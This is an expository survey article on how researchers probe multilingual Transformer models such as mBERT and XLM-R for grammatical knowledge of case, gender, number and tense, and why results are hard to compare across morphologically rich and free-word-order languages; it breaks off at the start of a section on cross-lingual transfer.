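# Testing grammatical knowledge in multilingual Transformers, and why results are hard to read for languages with rich morphology

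## How languages mark grammar, and how a model is tested for it

A multilingual language model is a single neural network trained on text in many languages, often about a hundred. The text has no grammatical labels, and the model is trained only to predict missing or upcoming words, so anything it learns about subjects, cases or verb endings is a by-product. Researchers have been trying to measure this grammatical knowledge since the late 2010s, mainly in Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models.

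Scores on such tests differ a good deal between languages, and the differences are hard to explain. This problem predates Transformers. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Linzen (2019), in *Studying the Inductive Biases of RNNs with Synthetic Variations of Natural Languages*, cited two earlier results on recurrent networks, the type of model that Transformers replaced. In one, models predicted verb agreement worse in English than in Russian, Italian or Hebrew. In the other, average performance on Basque was substantially worse than the figures for English. Neither result isolates a cause, because the models had learned from different corpora, the tested constructions were not always the same, and any two languages differ in several ways at once, such as how much they inflect, how they order words and whether they mark case. Most of these difficulties remain in work on multilingual Transformers.

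### Case, agreement and inflection

In *The nurse called the pilot*, word order shows who called whom. Swapping the two nouns makes the pilot the caller. Case marking shows these roles through the form of the noun phrase. In many languages, the subject is in the nominative case and the direct object is in the accusative. English keeps this distinction only in pronouns (*she saw him*, *he saw her*). German marks it mostly on the article, so *Hans sah den Mann* and *Den Mann sah Hans* both mean "Hans saw the man" (an example from Futrell, Mahowald and Gibson's 2015 paper, *Quantifying Word Order Freedom in Dependency Corpora*). Other cases mark roles such as recipient, place and instrument. Pollard's *Word Order* counts four cases in German, six in Russian and fifteen in Finnish.

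Agreement is the matching of features between words. An English verb in the present tense matches its subject in number (*the cashier gives*, *the cashiers give*). A Russian verb does too, and in the past tense singular it also matches the subject's gender. A Basque verb can agree with its objects as well as its subject. In an example from Ravfogel and colleagues, *kutxazainek bezeroari liburuak eman dizkiote*, "the cashiers gave the books to the customer", each noun carries its own case ending, and the single word *dizkiote* encodes all three participants, roughly as "they-them-to-her/him".

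Languages also differ in how they build inflected words. The phrase "in my houses" shows the two main types.

| Language | Form | Word by word |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish | *ev-ler-im-de* | house-PLURAL-my-in |
| Finnish | *talo-i-ssa-ni* | house-PLURAL-in-my |
| Russian | *v mo-ikh dom-akh* | in my-PREPOSITIONAL.PLURAL house-PREPOSITIONAL.PLURAL |

Turkish and Finnish are agglutinative, meaning that they build words by chaining affixes with roughly one meaning each. In Russian, which is fusional, the ending *-akh* expresses case and plural number together, and no part of it means "plural" alone. This difference matters for testing because a Finnish word that ends in *-ssa* is very likely in the "in" case whatever the rest of the sentence contains, so a program can often identify the case from spelling alone.

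One form often serves for several grammatical values, which linguists call syncretism. English *read* is both present and past. In Russian, the nominative and accusative are identical for much of the vocabulary. *Corpus evidence for word order freezing in Russian and German* (Berdicevskis and Piperski, 2020) lists inanimate masculine nouns, inanimate plurals, nearly all neuters, and feminine nouns that end in a soft sign (the apostrophe in transliteration). The form of these nouns does not show whether they are subjects or objects, so something else in the sentence has to.

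### What free word order means

In *Masha lyubit Vanyu*, "Masha loves Vanya", *Masha* is nominative and *Vanyu* is the accusative of *Vanya*. A speaker can arrange the three words in any of the six possible orders:

- subject first: *Masha lyubit Vanyu*, *Masha Vanyu lyubit*
- object first: *Vanyu lyubit Masha*, *Vanyu Masha lyubit*
- verb first: *lyubit Masha Vanyu*, *lyubit Vanyu Masha*

In all of them, Masha loves Vanya. Changing the endings but not the word order reverses the meaning, so *Mashu lyubit Vanya* means that Vanya loves Masha, although Masha comes first. Learners who use the Russian textbook *Mezhdunami* practise this by matching reordered captions to pictures of Masha watching Tolya and Tolya watching Masha.

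Russian word order has limits that the example may obscure. In *Slavonic free word order*, Jasinskaja and Šimík (2019) discuss a similar example, *Lenin citiruet Marksa* ("Lenin cites Marx"), and treat it as more of a teaser than a definition. Free movement mostly applies to whole phrases, such as a subject with its adjectives, within their own clause. The words of a phrase can be scattered across the sentence only in some circumstances. Speakers also tend to choose an order that begins with what the listener already knows and ends with what is new. For example, a natural Russian reply to "Who understood my question?" is *Vash vopros ne ponyal nikto*, literally "your question not understood nobody", with the object in front (Seržant, Alfimova and colleagues, 2025, *Efficient sentence processing significantly affects the position of objects in Russian*).

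The six orders are also not equally common. Berdicevskis and Piperski extracted 8,575 Russian clauses in which both subject and object were nouns. Subject-verb-object order accounted for 85 percent, object-verb-subject for 9 percent, and the other four together for about 6 percent. The proportions also vary with the kind of text. Seržant and colleagues cite older counts in which the object came before the verb in 52 percent of cases in colloquial speech but only 7 to 9 percent in scientific prose. Language models learn mainly from written text, so a model may assign a low probability to a grammatical verb-first Russian sentence only because that order is rare in writing.

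In the Russian sentence *mat' lyubit doch'* ("mother loves daughter"), both nouns have the same form in the nominative and the accusative, and the verb agrees equally well with either. The linguist Roman Jakobson held that the subject must come first in such sentences. Mahowald (2011), in *An LFG Approach to Word Order Freezing*, contrasts this sentence with *mama lyubit papu* ("mother loves father"), whose distinct endings let the object move to the front. But Mahowald adds that a suitable context may permit the object-first reading of the ambiguous sentence too. Seržant and colleagues state more firmly that both readings are possible and that the subject-first one is just more expected.

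Corpus counts support the weaker version. In 13 percent of the Russian clauses that Berdicevskis and Piperski collected, neither the nouns nor the verb marked which noun was the subject. These ambiguous clauses had subject-verb-object order 87 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for the rest, and 7.6 percent of them had object-verb-subject order. The small difference narrowly lost statistical significance once the analysis accounted for variation between individual verbs. So readers take the first noun in *mat' lyubit doch'* as the subject by default, but context can change that reading. Most real clauses of this kind are easy to understand anyway, because readers know, for example, that banks process payments and not the reverse. A model could use the same knowledge, which is one reason a correct answer about subjects and objects does not prove that it has learned the case system.

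The contrast between English and Russian suggests a general trade-off between fixed word order and word forms as ways to show grammatical roles, since using both is redundant. In *The statistical trade-off between word order and word structure*, Koplenig and colleagues (2017) looked for this pattern in more than 1,500 Bible translations in almost 1,200 languages. Their examples were Mandarin and Vietnamese for reliance on word order, and Quechua and Inupiatun for reliance on word structure. Across 34 languages, Futrell and colleagues found that all those with very free ordering of subject and object had case marking, but many languages with case marking did not have especially free order.

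It is easy to confuse the word orders a grammar permits with those writers usually choose, as Turkish shows. Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, name Turkish and Finnish as languages in which order mainly conveys topic and focus. But Tatariya, Poelman and de Lhoneux (2025), in *On the Interplay between Positional Encodings, Morphological Complexity, and Word Order Flexibility*, compared corpora and found that Turkish subjects and objects kept a fairly regular order, closer in regularity to English than to Hungarian. Flexibility is also a matter of degree. Levshina, Namboodiripad and colleagues (2023), in *Why we need a gradient approach to word order*, computed how often the subject precedes the object in online news in 31 languages and found a continuum, from Lithuanian, Hungarian and Tamil at the flexible end to French,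 English and Indonesian at the rigid end.

### The models and the data

Most of the early multilingual work used two models. Multilingual BERT, or mBERT, was released with the English model BERT and trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. Its developers sampled the largest Wikipedias less and the smallest more to make the training data more balanced. XLM-RoBERTa, or XLM-R, covers 100 languages and was trained on a much larger collection of web text. Both are masked language models, which means they were trained to predict hidden words in a passage from the context on both sides. Given *Masha ___ Vanyu*, such a model assigns every item in its vocabulary a probability of filling the gap.

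Such a model is a stack of layers. mBERT has twelve, and each computes a vector of 768 numbers, called the hidden state, for every token in the sentence. The hidden state depends on the surrounding words, so English *read* gets different vectors in "I read it yesterday" and "I read it every morning".

Generative models, the kind behind chatbots, instead predict each token from the ones before it. In languages with flexible word order, the verb can come before its subject, as in *lyubit Masha Vanyu*. A generative model's probability for the singular verb then cannot reflect the subject, which has not appeared yet, whereas a masked model can use the words on both sides of the verb.

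Tokens are often smaller than words. A tokenizer starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new unit, until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Common words end up whole, while rare ones are split into pieces. Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues (2023) report in *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models* that mBERT has a vocabulary of 118,000 subword tokens and XLM-R has one of 250,000, each shared among all the model's languages. They also measured fertility, the average number of pieces per word. In their sentences from 42 languages, it was 1.9 for mBERT and 1.7 for XLM-R. For the words whose grammar they were testing, it rose to 3.1 and 2.6, which they attribute to affixes making words longer. Because the merges are based on frequency, the cuts in *evlerimde* may not fall between its affixes. Each piece also has its own hidden state,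 so an experimenter who wants a single one for a word in three pieces has to choose a piece or combine them.

A Transformer also needs position encodings, which mark where each token stands, either as an absolute position (fifth token) or as a distance between tokens (two to the left). Without them, a model like BERT receives in effect an unordered bag of tokens, so all six versions of *Masha lyubit Vanyu* would be the same input. The endings would still show who loves whom if each name were a single token. But if the tokenizer split the names into stems and endings, the model could no longer tell which ending belonged to which stem. Tatariya and colleagues start from the tension that flexible word order might make position less useful, while heavy splitting of words might make it more useful.

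Researchers mostly take the correct answers from Universal Dependencies (UD), a collection of treebanks (sets of grammatically annotated sentences) that share one annotation scheme. It grew from 10 treebanks in 2015 to 217 in 122 languages by November 2021, according to Levshina and colleagues. The annotation gives each word's lemma (dictionary form), part of speech, features such as accusative case or plural number, and a labelled link to the word it depends on. In the Masha sentence, both names depend on the verb, one as subject and one as object. These links are the same in all six word orders, which makes UD convenient for separating grammatical structure from word order.

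### Three ways of testing

To test whether a model has learned the Russian accusative, a researcher can examine its hidden states. The researcher collects thousands of nouns in context with their UD case labels, runs the sentences through the model without changing its weights, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict each noun's case from its hidden-state vector. High accuracy on new sentences means that the vector contains case information in a form the probe can extract. In the tests that Acs and colleagues built, each item consists of a sentence, a target word and a feature such as tense. For *I read your letter yesterday*, the probe should output "past" for *read*. The present and past forms of *read* are spelled the same, so the vector has to include information from the context. For a Finnish noun ending in *-ssa*, information about the spelling is enough, because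 the ending marks the case.

A model may store a feature without using it to predict words, a caution that Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, repeat from earlier critics of probing. Perturbation experiments test more directly whether the model uses the feature. The researcher removes or alters a cue, for instance by replacing *Vanyu* with the dictionary form *Vanya* or by shuffling the sentence, and measures how the model's predictions or hidden states change. If predictions get worse, the model was relying on something that the change destroyed, but it is harder to tell what, because a change to a sentence seldom removes only one thing. Taktasheva, Mikhailov and Artemova (2021), in *Shaking Syntactic Trees on the Sesame Street*, used changes of increasing severity in English, Swedish and Russian, from reordering stretches of two to four words, through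 rotating whole branches of the syntax tree, to shuffling everything. They note that all six orders of the main constituents are acceptable in Russian. Rotating branches may therefore turn an English sentence into nonsense but a Russian one into a different correct sentence, so one should not expect models to be equally sensitive to it in both languages. Researchers can also use a more direct method, editing the hidden states and leaving the sentence unchanged.

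Minimal pairs test behaviour. The researcher writes two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, such as *Masha lyubit Vanyu* and the unacceptable *Masha lyubit Vanya*, and checks which one the model assigns the higher probability. For a generative model the score is a sum over the tokens t₁ to tₙ:

log P(sentence) = log P(t₁) + log P(t₂ | t₁) + … + log P(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

Researchers score a sentence with a masked model by hiding each token in turn and adding up the log probabilities of the correct tokens, each predicted from all the others, because the model does not define a probability for a whole sentence. When a word has several pieces, the visible pieces can make the hidden one easy to predict, which inflates the scores of long inflected words unless the method corrects for it. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the acceptable sentence gets the higher score, and guessing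 yields 50 percent.

A good result shows that the model's preferences follow the rule on those sentences, but not why. The accusative form may just be more frequent after that verb. Flexible word order also limits which pairs one can write. Moving a noun often makes an English sentence unacceptable, but in Russian the unacceptable sentence usually has to contain a wrong ending. Syncretism then rules out many candidates, since a noun like *doch'* has the same form in the nominative and accusative.

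### How much of the evidence is about English

Graichen and colleagues systematically reviewed research on syntax in Transformers. They kept 337 of 636 candidate articles, with a cut-off of 31 July 2025, and recorded 3,074 separate results. They group methods a little differently, into behavioural, probing and mechanistic, and count any study of internal components or dynamics as mechanistic.

The research concentrates on English and, almost as heavily, on the BERT family of models. Of the articles, 69 percent concern only English, and 91 percent include it. BERT alone accounts for 30 percent of the results, and BERT with its variants for 58 percent. Only 20 percent of the studies cover multilingual models alone, and another 14 percent cover both multilingual and monolingual ones. Generative models have dominated newer work, but 59 percent of the studies still cover only BERT-type models,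 which use the context on both sides of a word, and just 13 percent compare the two kinds. The search used English keywords and so probably missed some work published in other languages, but including it seems unlikely to change these figures much.

Of the 147 studies in the review that used probes, 85 percent reported recovering syntactic information, with little difference between grammatical phenomena. Results from behavioural tests varied more by phenomenon, with models doing better on agreement than on negation, for example. This suggests that probe accuracy is a poor guide to what a model can do with its grammar. Only 19 percent of the studies intervened on the model to test for cause and effect.

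Graichen and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 1,557 accuracy scores from outside the standard English benchmark, covering 76 studies and 113 languages. Accuracy rose by about 7 percentage points with each step up a scale of digital support, the amount of data and tools available for a language. Their analysis had no term for morphology or word order, so a low score for an inflected language with little text online could come from its grammar, the shortage of text, or the test. The evidence is also less broad than the number of languages suggests, because 77 percent of the scores on agreement and related features come from a single 2025 study by Jumelet and colleagues.

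## Classifiers that read case, gender, number and tense from hidden states

Acs and colleagues built 247 morphological probes in 42 languages, more than any earlier study. Each probe predicts one feature of a word, such as which case a Finnish noun is in or whether an English verb is past or present. The probes cover case, gender, number and tense in nouns, proper nouns, adjectives and verbs, wherever a language marks the feature and Universal Dependencies has enough examples. Sixty percent of them distinguish only two values, but the one for Hungarian noun case distinguishes 18. The collection is heavily weighted towards European languages, and almost a third of the probes are for Slavic languages.

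### Building a morphological probe

For the Finnish noun task, the researchers sampled 2,000 sentences for training, 200 for tuning and 200 for testing, each with one noun as the target. No target word appears in more than one set, so the classifier cannot succeed by memorizing the case of particular words. They dropped any value with fewer than 200 examples, which removed three of the fifteen Finnish cases, and limited the imbalance between common and rare values to three to one. Unlike some earlier work, they kept ambiguous forms such as English *read*.

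mBERT then processes each sentence with its weights frozen. Suppose the target is *talossa*, "in the house". The researchers take the hidden state of the word's last subword token from each of the twelve layers, along with that token's vector from the embedding layer, which is the model's input before it mixes in any context. They combine the thirteen vectors into one:

h = w₀x₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₂x₁₂

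x₀ is the embedding vector, x₁ to x₁₂ are the hidden states, and w₀ to w₁₂ are learned weights. A small neural network with one hidden layer of 50 units converts h into a probability for each of the twelve remaining cases. Training adjusts only this network and the thirteen weights, about 40,000 parameters, and leaves mBERT's 178 million unchanged.

For every task, the researchers tried the first and last tokens of the target word and kept whichever did better on the tuning data. The last token did better in 98 percent of tasks. This makes sense for languages that inflect mainly with suffixes. Wherever a tokenizer splits Turkish *evlerimde*, "in my houses", the last token contains at least the end of the case suffix *-de*. The pattern might not hold for languages that inflect mostly at the front of the word, which this collection hardly covers.

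### How much the probes recovered

A program can often work out a grammatical feature without a pre-trained model, so the accuracies need to be compared with baselines. Acs and colleagues used two main ones. The first was a character LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the sentence letter by letter and learns only from the 2,000 training sentences. Its score estimates how much can be learned from the probe data alone. The second was fastText, which is trained on large corpora and gives a word the same vector in every sentence, based on the letter sequences inside the word.

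The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the languages that have each task.

| Feature and word class | mBERT | XLM-R | Character LSTM | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case, nouns | 88.8 | 91.4 | 78.9 | 72.7 |
| Case, adjectives | 87.6 | 90.5 | 77.9 | 70.3 |
| Gender, nouns | 87.2 | 88.6 | 78.9 | 80.9 |
| Gender, proper nouns | 75.6 | 76.5 | 64.2 | 69.0 |
| Gender, verbs | 88.0 | 88.5 | 87.8 | 87.0 |
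| Number, nouns | 93.5 | 95.1 | 88.9 | 90.1 |
| Number, verbs | 95.8 | 97.0 | 95.1 | 95.2 |
| Tense, verbs | 91.7 | 94.1 | 90.7 | 90.9 |
| All 247 tasks | 90.4 | 91.8 | 85.0 | 83.3 |

Always guessing the most common answer would give 41.0 percent accuracy. The character LSTM beat one or both of the pre-trained models in only 8 of the 247 tasks, so pre-training helps on almost all of them, but it helps very little on verbs. A verb's ending usually shows its number and tense, and a network can learn those endings from 2,000 sentences. On the only task about tense in adjectives, which is in Estonian, the character LSTM was right every time and mBERT was right 98 percent of the time.

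For noun case, however, mBERT outperforms the character LSTM by about ten points. Its advantage is especially large for case and gender in Slavic languages, which have three genders, six to eight cases and a lot of syncretism. Russian *mama* ("mum") is nominative and *stola* ("of the table") is genitive, though both end in *-a*. To tell them apart by form, a classifier has to know which declension each noun follows, and the test nouns do not appear in its training data. mBERT may have learned this from the large amount of Russian text it has seen. The gap could therefore come from knowledge of vocabulary as well as from use of the surrounding sentence, and the averages do not separate the two.

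### Why the most inflected languages are not the hardest

None of the ten hardest tasks is in Hungarian, Finnish, Turkish, Estonian or Basque, which suggests that more inflection doesn't make a language harder to probe. The ten include tasks in German, Dutch, Icelandic, Irish, Latin, Albanian, Hindi and Arabic, and six of them are about gender. The lowest score is for the gender of Icelandic proper nouns, at 58.4 percent for mBERT and 64.7 percent for XLM-R.

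German proper-noun case comes next, at 66.6 and 68.8 percent, although German has only four cases. Acs and colleagues give two reasons. German marks case on the article, whose forms are highly ambiguous between cases and genders, and UD tags every word of a multiword name as a proper noun, so the target may be any word of the name. Scores for ordinary German nouns are higher but still low, at 72.9 percent for mBERT and 80.7 for XLM-R.

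On Arabic adjective case, mBERT reached 65.8 percent and XLM-R 72.2 percent. An Arabic adjective usually follows its noun and agrees with it in case, but the researchers suggest that the probe may see too few exceptions to learn them. Written Arabic also normally omits the short vowels that distinguish most case endings, so spelling offers few clues to case. Stanza, a standard toolkit for grammatical annotation, scored 81.6 percent on the same task, so the sentences contain more information about case than the probes extracted. On the gender of Icelandic names, Stanza scored only 59.2 percent, below XLM-R, but the sentences in that task may often contain no clue to gender.

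The probes for Finnish and German case measure different things. The Finnish probe can get most answers right if the hidden state preserves endings such as *-ssa*. Acs and colleagues found that masking nearby words barely affected case probes in Finnish and its relatives. The German probe can succeed only if information about the article reaches the noun's hidden state and the model has resolved the article's ambiguity. A model could therefore score higher on Finnish even if it has learned German grammar better than Finnish grammar.

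### Whether the classifier learns the task itself

A more general objection applies to every language. Hidden states identify the word they belong to, and a classifier with enough capacity can learn to attach labels to words whether or not the model represents the grammatical feature. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, drawn from the same set as the real labels, and kept that label wherever the word occurred. Since the labels are random, a classifier can only learn this control task by memorising. They then defined:

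selectivity = accuracy on the linguistic task − accuracy on the control task

They tested English part-of-speech tagging with hidden states from ELMo, a recurrent model that preceded BERT. A linear classifier reached 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3 and 92.8, for a selectivity of 4.5. The network was about as accurate as the linear classifier on the real task, but it could have obtained most of its score by memorising. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy. The larger network also often labelled singular names that end in *-s*, such as *Systems* in *Environmental Systems Co.*, as plural, perhaps because it combined the spelling with other signs of a proper noun.

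Control tasks are still in use. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) built one by giving every word in a part-of-speech dataset a random tag. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the model encodes the property.

The classifier's capacity does not seem to matter much for the 247 morphological probes. When Acs and colleagues replaced their network with linear classifiers and with larger networks, average accuracy changed by less than a quarter of a percentage point. A control task would add little, because the training and test sets share no target words, which already rules out memorising whole words. Hewitt and Liang point out that accuracy on a control task cannot exceed the share of test words that also occur in training, plus chance on the rest, so here it could not exceed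 chance.

High selectivity does not rule out that a probe has only learned the endings. In a control task, *talossa* ("in the house") and *autossa* ("in the car") get unrelated random labels, so their shared ending is useless, whereas in the real task the ending gives the answer. A Finnish case probe that relied only on endings would therefore be highly selective. Selectivity is a check against memorising, and for inflected languages a spelling baseline is at least as important.

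Control accuracy may not reflect the classifier alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that obtains labels by prompting the model. The method scored 74.48 percent on a control task for parts of speech, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. By selectivity it would have been the worst probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. One explanation is that pre-trained representations make random labels easier to learn.

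### The information-theoretic argument

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the distinction between finding a feature and learning the task. They treat probing as an attempt to estimate the mutual information between the label T and the hidden state R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, before one sees the hidden state, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's average prediction error, measured in bits, cannot fall below H(T | R). Subtracting that error from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the probe with the lowest error gives the tightest bound. On this view, researchers should use the best classifier they can train, even if it is complex.

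A model computes its hidden states from the sentence by a fixed procedure, so they cannot contain more information about case than the sentence does. If different sentences always produce different vectors, which is a mild assumption for vectors of several hundred real numbers, one could in principle reconstruct the sentence from them, so they also contain no less. A perfect probe would therefore measure how well Russian sentences determine case in Russian, and would reveal nothing about mBERT. The same would be true of a perfect probe on an untrained network, as long as the network kept different sentences distinct.

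Real probes are small and learn from limited data, and many defenders of probing care about how easily a classifier can extract a feature. Pimentel and colleagues accept this as a reasonable goal, but in 2020 they knew of hardly any attempt to define ease of extraction properly. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) defines it as the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states, including the bits needed for the probe itself. Memorising random labels takes a complicated probe, so the total is large even when accuracy is high. Unlike selectivity, this method does not require tuning the probe's settings by hand.

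Pimentel and colleagues also criticise control tasks for punishing memorisation, which is part of knowing a language. They instead measure how much a hidden state adds to a fixed vector for the word alone. They compared mBERT with fastText on part-of-speech tagging in eleven languages. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty remained with mBERT and 0.23 with fastText. The fixed vectors also did better in Finnish, Basque, Tamil and Indonesian, while mBERT did better in English (0.23 bits against 0.39). In theory, context can only add information, so mBERT's worse results must come from probes that had too little training data. mBERT had its largest advantage in Korean, which builds words much as Turkish does, so agglutination alone does not explain the differences between languages.

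They repeated the comparison on syntactic relations such as subject and object, which depend more on the sentence. mBERT improved on fastText in every language, by 12.2 percent of the total uncertainty in English but only 2.2 percent in Finnish and 1.2 percent in Turkish. Case endings in Finnish and Turkish already indicate a noun's role, so context would add less information. But mBERT may also be a weaker model of Turkish than of English, which would produce the same pattern.

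### Probing models with random weights

Another way to find out what training contributes is to probe an untrained model. Acs and colleagues probed two versions, one with random weights throughout and one that kept the trained embedding layer but had random weights in the Transformer layers above it.

| Model | Trained | Trained embeddings, random layers | Fully random | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
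| mBERT | 90.4 | 73.5 | 67.0 | 41.0 |
| XLM-R | 91.8 | 74.7 | 70.1 | 41.0 |

A probe on a network that was never trained on text thus reaches 67 or 70 percent accuracy on target words that were not targets in the probe's training data. This is probably because words share subword tokens. A random model still assigns the same starting vector to every occurrence of a token, so a classifier can learn that a certain final token goes with a certain case.

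The researchers chose not to use these random models as baselines. Earlier work had found that probes on random models depend on the identity of the words, whereas trained models represent words more abstractly. Their own results were consistent with this, since the random models scored about as well as their embedding layers alone, and masking neighbouring words or shuffling the sentence made almost no difference. If the two probes work in different ways, subtracting one score from the other does not isolate grammatical knowledge, so it is reasonable not to treat the gap of 17 to 23 points as a measure of it. The random models' high scores are still useful as an estimate of how well a probe can do with word pieces alone.

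### Morph Call and the features of masked words

In *Morph Call*, Mikhailov, Serikov and Artemova (2021) probed mBERT, XLM-R and two distilled models, which are smaller networks trained to imitate larger ones. They used logistic regression, a linear classifier, and tested English, French, German and Russian, which have different amounts of inflection. When a word was split into several pieces, they averaged the pieces' vectors, so the ending contributes less to the average in words with more pieces. This could lower scores for long inflected words even if the model represents them well.

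Their feature tasks test whether a word has a grammatical category, not which value it takes. In the Russian sentence *Chasy ostanovilis' cherez mesyats* ("The clock stopped in a month"), the probe has to identify that the verb *ostanovilis'* has number and the preposition *cherez* does not, but not whether the verb is singular or plural. This makes the tasks close to part-of-speech tagging, because the Russian words that have case are mostly nouns, adjectives and pronouns.

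Scores were high on a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1. Averaged over layers, mBERT scored 0.98 on Russian case, 0.96 on English number and 0.89 on German case. Russian, the most inflected of the four languages, had the highest scores on case, gender and number. But a classifier that used only short letter sequences, with no language model, scored 0.97 on Russian case, 0.95 on English number and 0.92 on German case, where it beat mBERT's average. The training and test sets shared no sentences, but they could share words, and the Russian case task had about 175,000 training examples, so the classifiers had plenty of opportunity to memorise words.

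Mikhailov and colleagues also replaced the target word with a mask token, which removes its spelling. For Russian case, mBERT's score fell to 0.74 and XLM-R's to 0.78. For English number, the two models scored 0.68 and 0.67. The models can infer something about a missing word from its context, though much less than the unmasked scores suggest. Russian case was the easiest of these properties to infer, probably because verbs and prepositions restrict where a noun can appear. The results also include a row for English gender, which is hard to interpret because the study elsewhere lists gender as absent from English.

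Training the models further to tag parts of speech slightly raised their scores on visible words, but mBERT's score for the gender of masked Russian words dropped from 0.67 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. A model can therefore score well on a feature when the word is visible and still fail completely to recover it from context.

They had a separate set of tasks on actual values, such as singular or plural, but for these they reported how many neurons a classifier needed rather than its accuracy. With the distilled version of mBERT, the classifier needed about 1,000 neurons for German case and somewhat under 1,500 for Russian. This difference may exist only because Russian has more cases to distinguish.

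### Whether inflected languages use different layers

*Morph Call* claims that knowledge of English morphology is spread across all of a model's layers, while knowledge of German, French and Russian morphology is in the middle and upper layers. If this were true, a probe on a single layer would favour some languages over others.

The study's own feature tasks give the claim little support. Scores followed much the same pattern across languages for number and gender, which levelled off between layers 5 and 8 of the twelve-layer models, and for case, which peaked around layer 4 or 5. Only person differed between languages, and there Russian, the most inflected of the four, resembled English. Classifiers could read person from all layers in those two languages, but mainly from layers 4 to 11 in French and German.

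Most of the support comes from tests in which a classifier had to detect sentences with a wrong ending. Mikhailov and colleagues ranked neurons by their weight in the classifier and found that, for errors in the number of the subject, the top neurons were spread over all layers in English but concentrated in the higher layers in the other languages. But the English task had only 471 training sentences, compared with 9,293 for Russian, and layer-by-layer probes for it scored between 0.51 and 0.53 on average, so they had learned almost nothing. When a probe cannot do a task, its top neurons may well look evenly spread. In three of the four models, the top neurons for gender errors in Russian predicates were also spread over all layers.

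Acs and colleagues probed each layer of mBERT and XLM-R separately. The embedding layer gave 80 percent accuracy for mBERT and 82.2 percent for XLM-R. Accuracy in the lower layers was about ten points below that of the weighted sum of all layers, but the gap nearly disappeared in the upper layers. This fits what *Morph Call* reports for inflected languages. But Acs and colleagues' results are averaged over all 247 tasks, only two of which are English, so we can't tell from them whether English is different.

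These figures suggest that the layer where a feature becomes readable may depend on how clearly a word's form shows it rather than on how much inflection the language has. The embedding layer contains no context, so its 80 percent must come from the word pieces, and the upper layers presumably add information from the rest of the sentence. A Finnish case ending should then be readable from the bottom of the network, but German case only after information from the article has reached the noun. Breaking down the same results by language could test this.

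Accuracy is also not a reliable way to tell which layer best encodes grammar. Hewitt and Liang found that ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate than its second for part-of-speech tagging (97.2 percent against 96.6), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Words may be easier to identify in the first layer, which would explain its small lead in accuracy. In their review, Graichen and colleagues found 56 studies that reported where syntactic probes worked best. This was most often in the middle layers, though the studies usually described syntactic information as stronger there, without claiming that other layers lacked it.

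### Inflection in generative models

Probing has become less common. Graichen and colleagues counted 27 probing studies of BERT-type models in 2022 and 11 in 2023, a fall that followed an influential critique of the method. Some newer work probes generative models instead. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, for inflectional categories such as plural and past tense. They tested 19 of the models in English. For Chinese, French, German, Russian and Turkish, they used Qwen2.5, the multilingual model mT5 and a small model trained on each language alone. Like Acs and colleagues, they took the last subword token. There is an extra reason to do this in a generative model, where only that token's hidden state can reflect the whole word.

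Linear probes were more than 90 percent accurate in most layers for every language except Turkish, where they reached 80 to 90 percent. Russian and German features were as readable as English ones throughout the network, which is further evidence against the contrast that *Morph Call* drew, at least for these models. Selectivity was between 0.4 and 0.6 (perfect accuracy is 1), with Russian and German near the top of that range.

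A probe's accuracy can stay nearly flat while what it relies on changes. At the input of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, a linear probe for English inflection had an accuracy of 0.912 but a selectivity of only 0.041, so it could learn random labels almost as well as real ones. A quarter of the way through the network, accuracy was 0.971 and selectivity 0.516. Similarly, in Pythia, another generative model, accuracy on English inflection was already high at the earliest training checkpoints, the first taken after a single step, while selectivity rose over the next few. Li and Subramani conclude that models learn inflection early, but word identity better explains the accuracy of a model that has barely begun training, as with the random models above.

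The low Turkish score seems to conflict with the idea that transparent endings make a probe easy. Li and Subramani found that frequent categories had high accuracy and rare ones accounted for most errors, most of all in Turkish, which they attribute to its long tail of rare forms. The design probably contributes too, because their control task only works if words recur between training and test data, which rewards memorising. Turkish nouns have many forms, so each one recurs less often, and the Turkish treebank is far smaller than the Russian one. Whether rich inflection helps or hurts a probe therefore depends partly on how the researcher splits the data.

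Tokenization may also affect the results. Li and Subramani cite a 2025 study in which Dang, Raviv and Galke compared mT5 with ByT5, a related model that reads bytes instead of subword tokens. Tokenization significantly affected how well the models represented morphology, particularly in morphologically rich languages.

Li and Subramani also changed the hidden states directly. They computed the average difference between the hidden states of, for example, past-tense and *-ing* forms, and added it to the hidden state of a word. In most models this changed the probe's prediction in 98 to 100 percent of cases. But they measured only the effect on the probe, so the experiment does not show that the model itself would produce different words.

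They also did not examine syncretic forms separately, so high accuracy on Russian does not show whether these models can distinguish nominative *doch'* ("daughter") from accusative *doch'*. A generative model cannot distinguish them when the word opens a sentence, because there is no preceding context.

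## Whether languages share one internal representation of grammar

A multilingual model could store the Russian accusative and the Turkish accusative in unrelated ways, and a separate probe for each language would still score well. To test for a connection, researchers train a probe on hidden states from one language and apply it unchanged to another. They call this zero-shot transfer because the probe gets no labelled examples in the second language.

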